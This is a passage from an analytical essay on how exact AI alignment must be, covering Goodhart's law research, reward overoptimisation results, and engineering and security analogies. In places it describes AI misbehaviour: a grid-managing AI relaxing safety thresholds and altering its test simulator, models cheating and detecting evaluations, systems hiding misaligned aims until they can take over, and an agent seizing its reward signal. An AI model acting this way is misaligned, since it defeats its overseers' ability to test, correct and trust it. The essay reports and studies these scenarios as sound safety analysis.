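where Var is the variance, a measure of spread. With equal variances, half of every increase in the score is real. The score exaggerates progress, but a higher score still means better answers on average, which is the harmless case of joint normality from *Goodhart's Curse*.

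Extremal Goodhart occurs when optimisation moves outside the range of cases where the proxy was accurate. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, a reward model learns to favour length, and an optimiser then produces answers far longer than anyone wants. Gao and colleagues think this is the main cause of the decline in their curves.

Causal Goodhart occurs when the proxy relies on something that accompanies quality but does not cause it. For example, informative answers may tend to be long, but padding an answer makes it longer without making it more informative.

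Adversarial Goodhart occurs when the system under training actively manipulates the proxy. Gao and colleagues didn't expect their models to be capable of this, and they warned that their curves might break down for models that are. This limits how far the experiments bear on the contest view, because the smooth, predictable decline occurred with optimisers that weren't trying to manipulate the proxy.

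They also used their formula to estimate the value of collecting fresh human feedback and retraining the reward model. If k rounds each cover an equal share of the distance d, and the coefficients stay the same from round to round, the final score rises by βd ln k. Retraining thus recovers some of the score that would have been lost to extremal errors, but none of the loss already included in α, such as that from ordinary noise.

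### Rare, enormous errors

Developers often penalise KL divergence from the original model during training, hoping to keep the new model where the reward model is accurate. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, proved that whether this can work depends on how likely very large errors are. They write the reward model's score as the true value plus an error. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the chance of exceeding a given level eventually falls more slowly than any exponential as the level rises, as it does for incomes or the sizes of cities. It is light-tailed if the chance falls at least as fast as some exponential, as it does for a normal distribution.

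Suppose a model originally gives answers with scores above t only extremely rarely, and training raises the probability of such answers to 10/t. They then contribute at least 10 to the average score. The KL divergence this costs varies enormously with the tail:

| Original chance of a score above t | KL cost at t = 1,000 | KL cost at t = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1/t³ (heavy tail) | 0.15 | 0.0003 |
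| e^(−t) (light tail) | 9.9 | 10 |
| Normal distribution (light tail) | about 5,000 | about 5 million |

When the scores have a heavy tail, the model can get a large average score by giving a vastly overrated answer once in 100,000 times and otherwise behaving almost exactly as before. The KL divergence penalty for such a small change is tiny. If the enormous scores come from errors rather than quality, the answers are no better than the original model's. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart.

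This isn't possible when the error has light tails. If the error is also independent of true value, and true value has no upper limit, then relaxing the penalty makes true value grow without limit. The easiest way to reach a very high score is then with an answer that is good and also somewhat overrated, whereas under heavy tails such a score almost always comes from one huge error.

Kwa and colleagues then checked which case applied to two open reward models, a 1.4-billion-parameter model and the 7-billion-parameter Starling. They scored 30,000 strings of random text fragments with each model, and another 16,000 texts written by a chat model with Starling alone. Most of the score distributions looked light-tailed, but Starling's distribution on random text was ambiguous. They also searched directly for inputs that Starling overrates. Producing the best one they found in 1% of outputs would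 have added more than 13 units of KL divergence and raised the average reward by less than 0.03. These results don't rule out heavy tails, because the search covered a tiny part of a space of more than 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible texts.

If reward models have light tails, as these measurements suggest, true quality should have kept rising in the experiments of Gao and colleagues, but it fell. Kwa and colleagues favour the explanation that errors aren't independent of quality. Answers that fool a reward model may do so through features that people dislike.

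One of their examples shows this without any heavy tail. True quality is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The score is exact for answers with quality below −1 or above 1, but for answers in between it has a normal error with mean 0 and standard deviation 2. The score is therefore unbiased at every level of quality. Yet nearly all answers that score above 10 are mediocre ones with large errors, because answers whose true quality is above 10 are far rarer. Even if the threshold is raised further, the answers that pass are almost never better than 1.

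So whether optimisation will help depends on which answers the errors favour, as well as on how quickly errors become rarer as they get larger.

### How much optimisation a proxy can support

Two theoretical papers from 2026 reach very different conclusions about how bad Goodhart's law is. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, asked how far one can safely optimise against a reward model trained on M comparisons. In their simplified setting, true rewards are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and the largest possible gain is roughly

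σ √(2 × min{K, ln M}),

where K is the KL divergence that the developer allows. The formula has a simple basis. M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, and the best of N normal draws is typically about σ√(2 ln N) above the average. Even perfect knowledge of which of those answers is best can't yield more than that.

The useful amount of optimisation therefore grows with the logarithm of the data. Collecting ten times as many comparisons raises it by only about 2.3 units of KL divergence. To double the largest gain, a developer has to raise the number of comparisons to the fourth power, from 600 to about 130 billion.

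In their experiments, a reward model with 70 billion parameters served as the gold standard, and the proxies had between 0.6 and 4 billion. They varied M from 600 to 300,000 and recorded the highest gold score at each size. For the smallest proxy, a linear fit to √(ln M) explained about 99% of the variation in that score, compared with 57% for a linear fit to M. A linear fit to ln M did almost as well as the first, so the exact form is less certain than the general finding that the amount of safe optimisation grows very slowly with more data.

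This is a fairly mild version of Goodhart's law. A developer who stops at the right point gets a real gain, though a small one if there is little data. But Aouad and colleagues measured the height of the peak, which is weak evidence of how bad the results get for a developer who optimises far past it. The proxy in their theory also scores each answer at its expected true reward given the data, so it rates an answer that nobody has compared as average. Real reward models can be confidently wrong about unfamiliar answers, and those errors cause the harm in extremal Goodhart.

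Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, give conditions under which optimisation is disastrous. They consider an AI that fully knows how its environment works and pursues an objective that depends only on outcomes and was fixed in advance by its designers. They compare two robots. One runs a random, untrained program and will fall over and lie there, which is useless but harmless. The other is superintelligent and maximises a random objective. Its competence makes it dangerous, because it will rearrange the world to suit that objective, and very few arrangements are good for people. They define catastrophe as doing worse than a threshold somewhere between these two results.

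Their main theorem gives a minimum for the information about people's preferences that a safe objective must contain:

information ≥ (1/a) × D.

Here a is the chance that a capable agent could bring about the single outcome that is most attainable overall, averaged over the environments it might face. D is a KL divergence that grows as good outcomes become rarer. The factor 1/a appears because designers don't know which outcomes will be possible. If the best outcome is out of reach, the objective has to rank the next best correctly too, and so on down a very long list.

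Whether the requirement is prohibitive depends on the numbers. Suppose the safety threshold is 0.5, competently pursuing a random objective would score about 0.001, and a is one in a billion. Then D is about 4 bits, and the objective needs about 4 billion bits, or half a gigabyte. A yes-or-no comparison carries at most one bit, so learning the objective from comparisons alone would take at least 4 billion of them, more than 13,000 times the largest dataset that Aouad and colleagues used. That is a lot, but not unimaginable, particularly as other human writing also carries information about what people want. Marklund and colleagues suggest much larger numbers for an AI that maintains a company's software, where specifying one outcome might take terabytes and the list might need millions or billions of outcomes.

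The theorem assumes that learning how good one outcome is reveals nothing about any other. Katja Grace expects learned values to behave very differently, and machine learning is meant to generalise from some cases to others. Marklund and colleagues relax the assumption by sorting outcomes into groups, with perfect generalisation within a group and none between groups. They argue that the requirement stays just as large if all the outcomes in a group are attainable in the same circumstances. If the circumstances differ within a group, the requirement shrinks, because some good member of the group is more likely to be available. Wentworth and Shah disagreed about how well preferences generalise to unfamiliar outcomes, and the theorem assumes a pessimistic answer.

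They also prove a result they call Goldilocks' law. Even a proxy with very little information about what people want can be better than doing nothing, if the designers limit how hard the AI optimises it. They observe that people can usually patch a particular failure once they find it. Their example is an AI that runs an electricity grid and has to minimise outages. It relaxes the safety thresholds that trigger protective shutdowns, then alters the simulator that tests its code. A designer could forbid both, but couldn't list every such trick in advance. The theory doesn't cover an AI that keeps learning about people's preferences as it acts, which they consider a promising way to avoid the problem.

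### Which assumptions favour which view

These results don't contradict one another, since they start from different assumptions, some of which favour the contest view and others the exactness view.

| Question | Favours the contest view | Favours the exactness view |
|---|---|---|
| What is wrong with the proxy? | It weighs the right things slightly wrongly | It leaves something out |
| How bad is having none of what it leaves out? | Bad, within limits | Bad without limit |
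| When does the score go badly wrong? | Very rarely, and regardless of quality | More often, or mainly on bad answers |
| How far does optimisation go? | It stops near the peak | As far as the optimiser can take it |
| Can people change the objective? | Yes, faster than harm builds up | No, they fix it once |
| Does knowledge of preferences carry over to new situations? | Mostly | Hardly at all |

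The rows aren't independent. People who can change the objective quickly can tolerate an omission, and those who stop early may never reach the answers that the score gets wrong. Current practice has features from the left-hand column, since developers limit how far training moves a model and can collect fresh feedback. But Marklund and colleagues point out that limiting an AI's capabilities also limits what it can achieve, so a developer has a reason to push further. Stopping near the peak also requires knowing where it is, which is hard for a developer who has only the proxy score, because that score keeps rising even after the gold score that Gao and colleagues could see has started to fall.

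### Could a simple model show the worst case?

None of these models contains anything that could count as human extinction. In *Extinction Risks from AI*, Kovarik, van Merwijk and Mattsson (2024) ask what a model would need to test what they call Extinction-level Goodhart's Law, the hypothesis that virtually any goal specification, pursued to the extreme, would lead to human extinction. They take no position on whether it is true, and they stress that it is a claim about the limit of extreme optimisation, not a prediction that anyone will reach that limit.

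The argument that an AI with a misspecified goal would kill people has four steps. First, people will specify their values imperfectly, because concepts such as happiness or being alive are hard to define in physical terms. Second, an AI with a misspecified goal has reasons to disrupt its surroundings, since almost anything can serve as a resource. Third, enough disruption would kill people, who depend on their bodies and environment. Fourth, a sufficiently powerful AI could get around any restrictions, for example by manipulating people, building other agents or physically disabling the safeguards.

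Kovarik and colleagues illustrate their method with a rocket aimed at the Moon. Someone objects that the rocket will miss because the Moon moves. A model in which the Moon stands still can't test this objection, however precise it is otherwise. Similarly, a model that could test the extinction argument must not contain "human" or "harm" as basic elements. It has to allow an agent to take apart nearly anything in the environment, and include outcomes that represent extinction. It also needs at least one of the routes around restrictions, such as other agents that react flexibly, or safeguards inside the world where the AI can reach them.

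By this standard, we can learn little about extinction from Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model. It represents what people care about as a list of labelled quantities, and the limits on the robot as equations that the robot can't tamper with. Their theorem shows how an omission can become harmful, but not whether real omissions would kill everyone.

Each requirement makes a model more complicated, and a mathematical proof needs a model simple enough for experts to find the best strategies and show that they are best. Kovarik and colleagues therefore suggest that current scientific methods may be unable to detect the process that would cause extinction, if there is one. Nobody should test this hypothesis directly, because that would risk extinction. Experiments in a model too complicated to solve could still be useful, but they would show what particular agents do in it, not what happens in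 the limit of extreme optimisation.

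## Space probes, bridges and steam engines

Nobody can safely test the extreme case, so people who disagree about alignment often reason from older engineering projects. But engineering can be unforgiving because a tiny error may wreck the machine, because the builders may get no second attempt, or because they may not understand the conditions the machine will face. Only the first reason directly supports the view that alignment must be exact, since projects with no second attempt or with poor theory can also fail through large mistakes.

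### A probe that went silent

NASA launched Mars Observer in September 1992 to study the planet's atmosphere, geology and climate. According to Nautilus' *This Mars Probe Went Missing* (2025), the probe went silent on 21 August 1993, a few days before it was due to enter orbit around Mars.

Nobody could examine the wreck, and investigators never proved a single cause. The best guess, according to LePage (2014), is that a small amount of oxidiser leaked past a valve during the long cruise. When the craft later pressurised its fuel tanks, the oxidiser met the fuel and broke the plumbing. Escaping propellant would have sent the craft into a tumble it couldn't recover from. A NASA report also suggested a fuel leak, among other possibilities.

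The leak may have been small, but the decisions behind it were more than slight errors. Both relied on experience from conditions that differed from the ones the probe met. The Space Review reports that, seven months before launch, planners chose to postpone pressurising the tanks because the Viking spacecraft had had propulsion trouble on their way to Mars. A lesson from an earlier mission may therefore have helped to cause the loss. The article *Mishaps in Space* adds that the braking engine used hardware designed for Earth satellites, which didn't suit months of coasting through deep space.

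Engineers could not repair Mars Observer because the fault also cut off contact. Time's *Lost in Space* reports that engineers restored 70% of the function of Galileo, another NASA probe, after its main antenna failed to open. This was possible because Galileo still responded to commands, whereas none of Mars Observer's backup systems did. An error is much more dangerous if it also disables the means of correcting it.

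Mariner 1, a NASA probe meant for Venus, is a better example of the need for precision. Jatan explains in *A brief history of space missions lost to human errors* that a programmer left a hyphen out of an equation, so the rocket's guidance system received false information and an officer had to destroy the rocket in flight. The loss was expensive, but NASA corrected the error, and Mariner 2 made the first successful flyby of Venus soon afterwards.

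NASA has often needed this second chance. The Space Review counts four failures among the first seven missions NASA sent to Mars after the Vikings. Two of the lost craft, Mars Climate Orbiter and Mars Polar Lander, failed about ten weeks apart in 1999, according to the dates in NASA's *Significant Incidents In Uncrewed Missions*. Steven Adler, in his review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, points out that a space agency can try again with a few years' work and hundreds of millions of dollars. Probes show how untested conditions and small mistakes ruin single missions, but not what happens when there is no next mission, so anyone who uses them to argue about AI has to argue that part separately.

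### Aiming at the Moon

Yudkowsky made a different comparison with spaceflight in a fictional dialogue, *The Rocket Alignment Problem* (2018). Its characters live in a world with aeroplanes but no calculus or theory of gravity. Alfonso assumes that a pilot can point a craft at the Moon and steer on the way. Beth works for an institute that closely resembles Yudkowsky's own, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). She says that nobody knows which path leads to the Moon, and that following it may not involve pointing the craft's nose at the Moon.

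Alfonso's plan fails because the Moon moves during the trip. It travels at about 1 km per second, so after three days it is about 260,000 km from where it was at launch, or some 75 times its own width. A navigator who aims at the centre of its disc at launch misses by roughly that distance, and aiming more exactly doesn't help.

Beth's institute is studying how fast to fire a cannonball so that it circles the Earth forever. Alfonso finds this absurd, since nobody plans to travel by cannon. Beth replies that anyone who could land a rocket on the Moon would find the cannonball problem easy, so it is alarming that her colleagues can't solve it.

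Beth also denies wanting perfection. She expects pilots to steer, and says that her work is meant to get past a chance of success of roughly zero, not to raise it from 99% to 100%. By her estimate, a thoroughly understood plan might deserve 85% confidence under the best conditions, while one that merely sounds plausible deserves almost none. In this analogy, the problem is hard mainly because theory is lacking, and less because repair is limited. Beth does suspect that steering fins will stop working high up, so a pilot who starts on a bad course may not be able to turn around.

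The dialogue illustrates Yudkowsky's view of alignment but gives no evidence for it, as one of its defenders acknowledged in a later discussion. A sceptic in that discussion thought that engineers could learn from launches that missed, fit a rough curve relating the rocket's thrust to the Moon's position, and get close enough without a full theory of gravity. Rocket builders do learn from failures. *The Rocket Alignment Problem, Part 2* (Zvi, 2023) describes a SpaceX rocket that blew up before reaching orbit. As far as Zvi knew, nobody was hurt, and the company would try again once it had repaired the launch pad. Failures that people can recover from can partly make up for weak theory, so a lack of theory is most dangerous to people who couldn't recover from a failure.

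In *My objections to "We're all gonna die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"* (2023), Quintin Pope argues that rocket science is a poor analogy for machine learning. Developers can double the size of a neural network, or the amount of training data, and it will usually still work, whereas a rocket with doubled fuel tanks would probably explode. The usual reply is that Pope's example concerns capability, while the analogy concerns aim. A navigator who doubles the thrust of a manoeuvre will miss the Moon, unless the craft can correct its course. One of Pope's defenders answered that machine learning tolerates so many changes of this kind that nobody should apply intuitions from rocketry to it without separate evidence.

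The rejoinder seems right about the example, because a larger network may be doing the wrong thing well. But size sometimes affects aim too. Gao and colleagues found that larger reward models withstood more optimisation before true quality fell, which gives Pope's broader point some support within the range they tested.

Yudkowsky has also used rockets to argue that his own mistakes probably don't mean alignment is easier than he thinks. If someone building a rocket for the first time is wrong about something, it would be surprising if the mistake made the rocket fly twice as high on half the fuel. A critic replied that this confuses building a rocket with estimating in advance how hard it will be to build. An estimator may notice that the heat of re-entry would destroy the ship but fail to think of heat-resistant tiles, and so be too pessimistic.

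### The first critical try

Yudkowsky's most detailed case for pessimism is *AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities* (2022), an essay that MIRI hosts. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do.) Although he also wrote that value is fragile, he sets a very low bar for success here, saying that "if there are any survivors, you solved alignment". He would accept an AGI that carries out some hugely important engineering task with a less than 50% chance of killing over a billion people. He says that he isn't asking for exact human values, mathematical proof or certainty.

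Yudkowsky attributes most of the danger to the first critical try. People can learn a lot from weaker systems, but the first time they run one that could kill everyone, a bad enough mistake would leave nobody to learn from it. He expects that people would find out which ideas work if they had a hundred years and unlimited retries. He thinks they could probably build an aligned superintelligence in six months if they had a textbook from a century in the future.

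He also thinks there is a time limit. If the leading developer holds back, others will be able to build something equally dangerous within a few years. He argues that a weak system that does no harm doesn't solve this problem, since it can't stop someone else from building a strong one.

Developers must therefore train for good behaviour in safe conditions and hope that it carries over to dangerous ones. Yudkowsky gives several reasons to expect trouble. A very capable system has options that a weaker one lacks, and some problems may appear only once a system has those options. A problem that an earlier patch suppressed may come back. If capability rises sharply, many of the assumptions behind earlier safety work may fail at once.

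He tries to estimate how many problems will appear late. One of them is that an AI might deliberately look more aligned than it is. With no other information, we might guess that this problem appears about midway, with around half the problems of superintelligence appearing after it. Little evidence supports this guess, but the concern doesn't depend on the exact fraction, because tests for the remaining problems become harder to trust once a system can fake good behaviour.

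Developers could try to produce the later problems early, in a laboratory. Yudkowsky agrees that this helps if they predict which problems will arise, create realistic versions of them, and find solutions that still work in the real case. He doubts that they will do all three.

Christiano replied in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022). He shares much of the worry. He thinks that powerful AI systems have a good chance of deliberately and irreversibly disempowering humanity, and that there may be no strong agreement about the danger until it is already serious. But he objects that talk of a first critical try plays down what people can learn from non-critical ones. Even if the first dangerous system has to be safe, developers could already have learned most of what they need from earlier systems.

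Yudkowsky grants that weaker systems provide information, so the two disagree about how much of it will carry over. His main evidence that little of it will carry over is human evolution. Natural selection favoured people who left many descendants, and for a long time human desires served that end fairly well. Then, very quickly by evolutionary standards, people invented contraception and much else. Kraus (2025), in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, objects that no engineer was watching evolution, pausing it to check on progress, or inventing test cases. Evolution shows that a process can select for one thing and produce creatures that want another, but it is weaker evidence about what will happen when developers check for this failure as they go.

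One problem on Yudkowsky's list has already appeared in systems too weak to take over the world. Models increasingly cheat and recognise when someone is evaluating them, according to Lawrence Chan, a former researcher at the AI testing organisation METR, cited in Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026). This supports Christiano's position, because researchers can study the behaviour while mistakes are survivable. It also makes other findings from these systems less reliable, since testers now have to guess how a model that notices a test would behave outside one.

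### Before and after

In the chapter "A Cursed Problem" of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares's case centres on the first critical try. They argue that before some point, an AI can't kill everyone or resist attempts to change its goals. After that point it can, so the methods that keep it safe must already work. They compare this with space probes, nuclear reactors and computer security. In computer security, a defence has to hold against an intelligent opponent.

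Of the three, the reactor is the best example of a need for precision. Each fission releases neutrons that can cause further fissions. Engineers use k for the average number of further fissions that each fission causes, and the power stays constant when k = 1. In a uranium reactor, about 0.65% of the neutrons emerge with a delay, often of several seconds, which slows the growth in power when k is only slightly above 1. At k = 1.001, the power takes more than half a minute to double, which gives operators time to react. At k = 1.0075, less than 1% higher, the chain reaction grows without waiting for the delayed neutrons. If each generation takes a ten-thousandth of a second, the power then rises more than ten thousandfold within one second, and the reactor can explode unless something counteracts the rise.

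Reactor engineers can work within this narrow margin because they know where it is. They keep k away from the dangerous value and install controls that react faster than people. Adler notes that nobody knows the corresponding line for AI, and that developers rely on what the book calls "folk theories" of when AI will behave well. In the reactor analogy, precision matters a great deal, and good theory makes it achievable. The analogy holds only if AI capabilities can grow out of control in a similar way, for example if AI systems build better ones faster than people can check them.

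*AGI Ruin* also compares a powerful AI to a reactor core, which stays safe only while its designers actively maintain certain properties. A sponge is safe however badly someone designs it, because it can't do anything dangerous.

*A Closer Look at Before and After*, a supplement on the book's website, asks readers to imagine testing their colleague Bob before making him dictator of their country. They could first let him play dictator of a town. But Bob would know that the townspeople were watching and could still throw him out, so his good behaviour would reveal little about what he would do with an army. A researcher could try to trick an AI into believing it has a real chance to seize power, but an AI that falls for the trick differs from one that can recognise a real chance.

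The supplement's example from physics is Newton's mechanics. Its predictions were very accurate, and after centuries of tests a scientist might have trusted it to send a cargo to a distant star. At 30 km per second, Newton's formula for kinetic energy is wrong by less than one part in a hundred million. At nine-tenths of the speed of light, it gives less than a third of the true energy. Before Einstein, the warnings were small anomalies, such as a slight discrepancy in Mercury's orbit. A theory's high accuracy in the tested range is little evidence of its accuracy far outside it, unless one knows why the theory works and where it should stop working.

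Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that developers need an unusually strong theory of how AI systems think and of how their thinking changes as they become more capable. Their argument does not depend on small errors in values being fatal. It would apply even if a wide range of values were acceptable, as long as nobody could tell whether a system's values would stay within that range.

Several critics accept that conditions will change but doubt that they will change so much. In the discussion of *A non-review of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, one person observed that a machine built in America usually works in Australia. The two places are alike in the ways that matter for the machine. Anyone who argues that the conditions differ still has to show that they differ in a relevant way.

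An alignment researcher in the same discussion proposed replacing the single Bob with a long series of Bobs. The early ones do the work of interns, later ones manage teams, and one eventually becomes a real mayor. If these systems tended to pursue hidden goals, mistakes would expose some of them well before any could take over a country. The researcher expected increasingly large failures along the way, and thought that if people failed in the end, they would have missed many chances rather than one.

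Others replied that a capable system has an obvious reason to wait. Bob gains nothing by rebelling as an intern, so the interns would behave well whether or not the later Bobs are loyal. Developers may catch and correct many clumsy schemers, but they can't test their improved monitoring against a real opportunity for takeover until one exists. If the monitoring fails then, they can't improve it and try again.

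The researcher found it implausible that a model would hide its aims perfectly while still failing at other tasks, and would also care enough about later models' success to wait for them. This is a real difficulty for the pessimists, because their argument requires systems that are patient and good at hiding before they are strong enough to win, and that stay hidden through several generations. If early models are impatient or clumsy, developers get warnings. But warnings help only if people act on them, and another commenter feared that researchers would push the measured failure rate down and mistake this for solving the problem.

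Adler considers whether detecting misalignment early and switching the system off would avoid the difficulty. He points out that the detection scheme would then have to work on its own first real try. But he is torn about this argument, because it seems extra layers should add some safety. They do if they fail independently. Three such layers, each with a 10% chance of failing, would all fail only one time in a thousand. If one clever strategy can defeat all three together, they are hardly safer than a single layer.

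### Tolerance for error

On the book's website, Yudkowsky and Soares say they don't see alignment as all-or-nothing. They say that alignment needn't be perfect to produce excellent long-term results, and that designers who know what they are doing could in principle build an AI with some tolerance for error. But they expect partial alignment to be catastrophic anyway, because an AI could act kindly 95% of the time at present for many different reasons, most of which would not lead to a good future.

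These statements are compatible if success has a threshold. A bridge can carry traffic even if it differs from its plans in hundreds of places, but not if it stops 95% of the way across the river. Yudkowsky and Soares think that current methods fall well short of the threshold and that better theory would let designers exceed it by a wide margin. Their position is much closer to saying that nobody knows how to align an AI yet than to saying that every detail must be exact.

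Kraus complains that the book doesn't make clear why there should be a clean break between AI systems weak enough to study and those strong enough to be dangerous. If capability rises smoothly, each generation could help people align the next. The authors answer that their argument doesn't depend on how fast capability rises. They say their best guess is that intelligence has thresholds, but the AI in the book's takeover story is not far beyond human ability.

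They are right that even slow progress must eventually produce the first system able to take over. But speed affects how much that system differs from the last one developers studied. A smaller step leaves less room for surprises and more time to look for them. Kraus also warns that the comparisons can be chosen to suit the conclusion. The authors list ways in which superintelligence would be harder to handle than nuclear weapons. He replies that nuclear weapons descended from lethal explosives, whereas the precursors of superintelligence have so far been mostly fairly harmless chat assistants.

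### A steam carriage without brakes

Chris Olah, an AI researcher, once graphed opinions about how hard alignment is, with the steam engine marking one of the easier cases. Evan Hubinger, who leads an alignment team at Anthropic, said that if developers only have to train away easily detected bad behaviour, they are in the easy part of the graph, and he didn't expect them to fail there. The essay *If AI alignment is only as hard as building the steam engine* (2026) disputes this, arguing that even a steam engine would be a deadly project for builders who couldn't retry.

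Thomas Savery patented a steam pump in 1698, and later inventors fixed its many problems over decades. In 1769, after four years of work, Nicolas-Joseph Cugnot produced a steam-powered vehicle. It had no brakes, and by some accounts he drove it into a wall. Earlier steam devices were stationary, so they hadn't needed brakes. In the essay's thought experiment, readers start Cugnot's project in 1765 and die if they get anything important wrong.

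Like the mind without boredom in Yudkowsky's thought experiment, the carriage lacked a whole component. Even a roughly made brake would have been enough, and no improvement to the boiler could have replaced it, so the problem wasn't one of precision. The theory wasn't especially deep either, since carts had to stop long before 1769. The builder hadn't needed a brake on earlier machines, and under the rule against retries, an ordinary oversight like this is fatal.

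The essay describes two ways in which AI developers could repeat this. They might align one model, scale it up, and find that their methods now fail in ways they could fix if the new model left them time. Or they might know how to align a superintelligence but skip the work because a competitor is close behind. Many companies hope to use a well-aligned AI of roughly human ability to align its successors. According to the essay, this plan is less worrying if alignment is easy, but nobody has tried it, and people will find it harder to judge the results as they hand over more of the work.

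Readers raised some good objections. One thought that Olah's graph measures total effort, so a problem as hard as the steam engine needn't go wrong the way steam engines did. Others thought that the easy case already assumes that mistakes are correctable, or that lessons from smaller models carry over. If so, the essay has made the problem harder by adding an unstated rule against retries. Another asked how the essay gets from a new problem being possible at the next step to its being likely.

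A rule of Pierre-Simon Laplace's gives a feel for that last dispute. Suppose that we start with no idea how often a step up in capability brings a new, serious problem, and that n steps have passed without one. If the steps are alike, the chance that the next brings a problem is

1 / (n + 2).

After eight uneventful steps, it is 10%. The reader is right that this falls well short of "likely", but bringing it down to 1% would take 98 uneventful steps. Understanding why the methods work could justify confidence much sooner. However, the calculation would be too optimistic if the final step were unlike the others.

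### Being safe and being known to be safe

John Wentworth's comparison with testing a bridge design distinguishes whether a bridge is sound from whether anyone has checked it. The other analogies treat these as one question, but a bridge may be sound even if nobody has checked it.

Yudkowsky has the same distinction in mind when he asks for "justifiable cause to believe" that a powerful AI won't kill everyone. He complains that AI developers put less effort into looking for flaws in their plans than engineers put into double-checking an ordinary bridge. He could be right even if today's methods would produce a safe system.

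The less an engineer knows about a bridge's strength, the higher the chance of collapse, even if the expected strength is the same. Suppose the heaviest load a bridge will meet averages 100 tonnes, with a standard deviation of 10, and its expected strength is 200 tonnes. Assume that load and strength are independent and normally distributed. If good testing has narrowed the uncertainty about strength to a standard deviation of 20 tonnes, the chance of collapse is about 4 in a million. If the engineer knows little about the steel and the standard deviation is 60 tonnes, the chance is about 5%.

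The ignorant engineer can compensate by overbuilding. Raising the expected strength to about 370 tonnes, with the same uncertainty, brings the risk back to a few in a million. The beams don't have to be exactly right, and a generous margin allows for undiscovered mistakes. The bridge is therefore a poor analogy for the exactness view, but a good one for the importance of theory and testing. Overbuilding works only because engineers know that more strength makes a bridge safer. For AI, it isn't clear what quantity corresponds to strength, or how to measure it in a system that may behave differently when tested.

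The calculation also assumes that loads are random. A margin large enough for traffic and wind may give no protection against a saboteur who has studied the plans.

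## The comparison with computer security

Security engineers have to plan for a saboteur from the start, and many alignment researchers think they should do the same. *Useful Does Not Mean Secure* makes this point by changing the usual bridge analogy. An ordinary bridge with a flaw may fall down, but a powerful AI with a flaw is more like a bridge that looks for its own weak points, hides them from inspectors until it can collapse all at once, and then brings down all the other bridges.

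### Why small flaws matter in security

A bridge builder needs a design that stays up, while a security engineer needs one that defeats every attack an opponent can think of. The secure design is harder to find, and also harder to recognise, because one that has survived every attack so far may still fail against the next.

Attackers can also combine flaws. Suppose a program has a dozen minor bugs, and each occurs independently in about one ordinary request in a thousand. Any given three will occur together about once in a billion ordinary requests, so the developers may never see it happen. An attacker who knows about all three can trigger them together every time. Testing each bug separately takes 12 tests, but there are 4,083 combinations of two or more, even ignoring order.

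Ordinary features can be as useful to an attacker as bugs. In *Beyond Planted Bugs in “Trusting Trust”*, Bratus, Darley and colleagues (2014) warn that programmers can't trust even their own code if it accepts arbitrary inputs from the Internet. Sooner or later, some mixture of bugs and features lets outsiders use the program to run their own instructions.

A tiny leak can be enough. Imagine a program that demands a 20-character password and answers only yes or no. Its builder has proved mathematically that it never gives any other answer. If each character has 64 possible values, there are about 10³⁶ passwords, far too many to guess. But suppose the program compares a guess with the password one character at a time and stops at the first mismatch. It then takes slightly longer to reject a guess whose first character is right. An attacker can try all 64 first characters, keep the slowest,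 and move on to the second, so the whole password takes at most

64 × 20 = 1,280 guesses.

Network delays add noise to the timing, but even if the attacker has to repeat each guess a thousand times, 1.3 million tries are enough. Researchers demonstrated a more complicated timing attack on encrypted web servers in 2003.

The builder's proof was valid, but it covered what the program answers and not how long it takes to answer. *Guarantees in Security* (2024) describes this as a general problem and says that formal guarantees about real systems have been unreliable in practice. It recommends systematically looking for cases where a guarantee fails and strengthening the system each time.

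Bruce Schneier, a cryptographer, popularised the term "security mindset" for the habit of asking how something could be made to fail. One of his examples is SmartWater, a liquid with an identifier unique to its owner, who paints it on valuables to prove ownership. Schneier noted that he could paint his own SmartWater on someone else's valuables, then call the police and claim them as his.

People with this habit fix flaws that look harmless. Some companies used to send email from a made-up address at donotreply.com, assuming that any replies would disappear. Then someone registered the domain and began receiving them, including returned messages that contained bank statements. The developers of OpenBSD, an operating system designed for security, treat every bug that crashes the system as a security flaw, even if nobody can see how to exploit it. Their standard is close to exactness because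 they have opponents, and they don't trust themselves to tell which small errors a cleverer person could use.

### The AI safety mindset

Yudkowsky's "AI safety mindset" applies this habit to systems that nobody designed to be hostile. His main example is AIXI, the computer scientist Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal agent that maximises a reward signal. Hutter imagined the programmers controlling the signal, but others pointed out that the agent would get more reward by seizing control of it and preventing anyone from ever taking it back. The agent would be doing exactly what its definition requires, not malfunctioning.

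In another example, the AI researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber suggested that an AI could learn to do science and make art if it wanted to compress its sensory data. Understanding the world does make data easier to compress. But Yudkowsky points out that the AI could do much better by building devices that send it encrypted strings of zeros and then reveal the key. The data would look like noise until the key arrived, and then the AI could compress it almost completely. Yudkowsky suspects that Schmidhuber stopped searching once he found options he liked.

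Nate Soares similarly argues that alignment is difficult because systems have to withstand intelligent searches for loopholes. An attacker may chain together a dozen flaws that are harmless on their own, and a powerful AI searching for high scores may likewise reach strange, extreme situations that its programmers never imagined. Soares stresses that alignment research aims to prevent adversarial behaviour before it begins, because trying to outsmart an arbitrarily intelligent opponent is "a losing game".

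Yudkowsky agrees, and distinguishes three levels of security: one that stops your little brother from reading your files, one that stops a major government, and one that stops a superintelligence from getting what it wants. He thinks the last is unobtainable, and that people who somehow had it would find it very hard to know they did. Even against a government, good encryption may at best force its agents to break into your house. A superintelligence could also manipulate the people it talks to, and human brains have no security guarantees. Yudkowsky accepts physical barriers as a possible backup, but wants the first line of defence to be an AI that doesn't want to hurt anyone.

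He proposes a severe test for this, which is to ask what the AI would do if it suddenly knew everything and could bring about any outcome it chose. If it would do something terrible, its designers should treat this as a bug now, however weak the real system is. Taylor et al. (2016), in a research agenda for MIRI, similarly consider a safety method unsatisfactory in the long term if it depends on the system failing to discover some fact or think of some strategy.

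These standards are hard to reconcile with the contest view. They make sense if nobody can predict how capable a system will become. A designer who could reliably limit the system's capabilities would have less reason to prepare for it to become omnipotent.

### An adversary of limited strength

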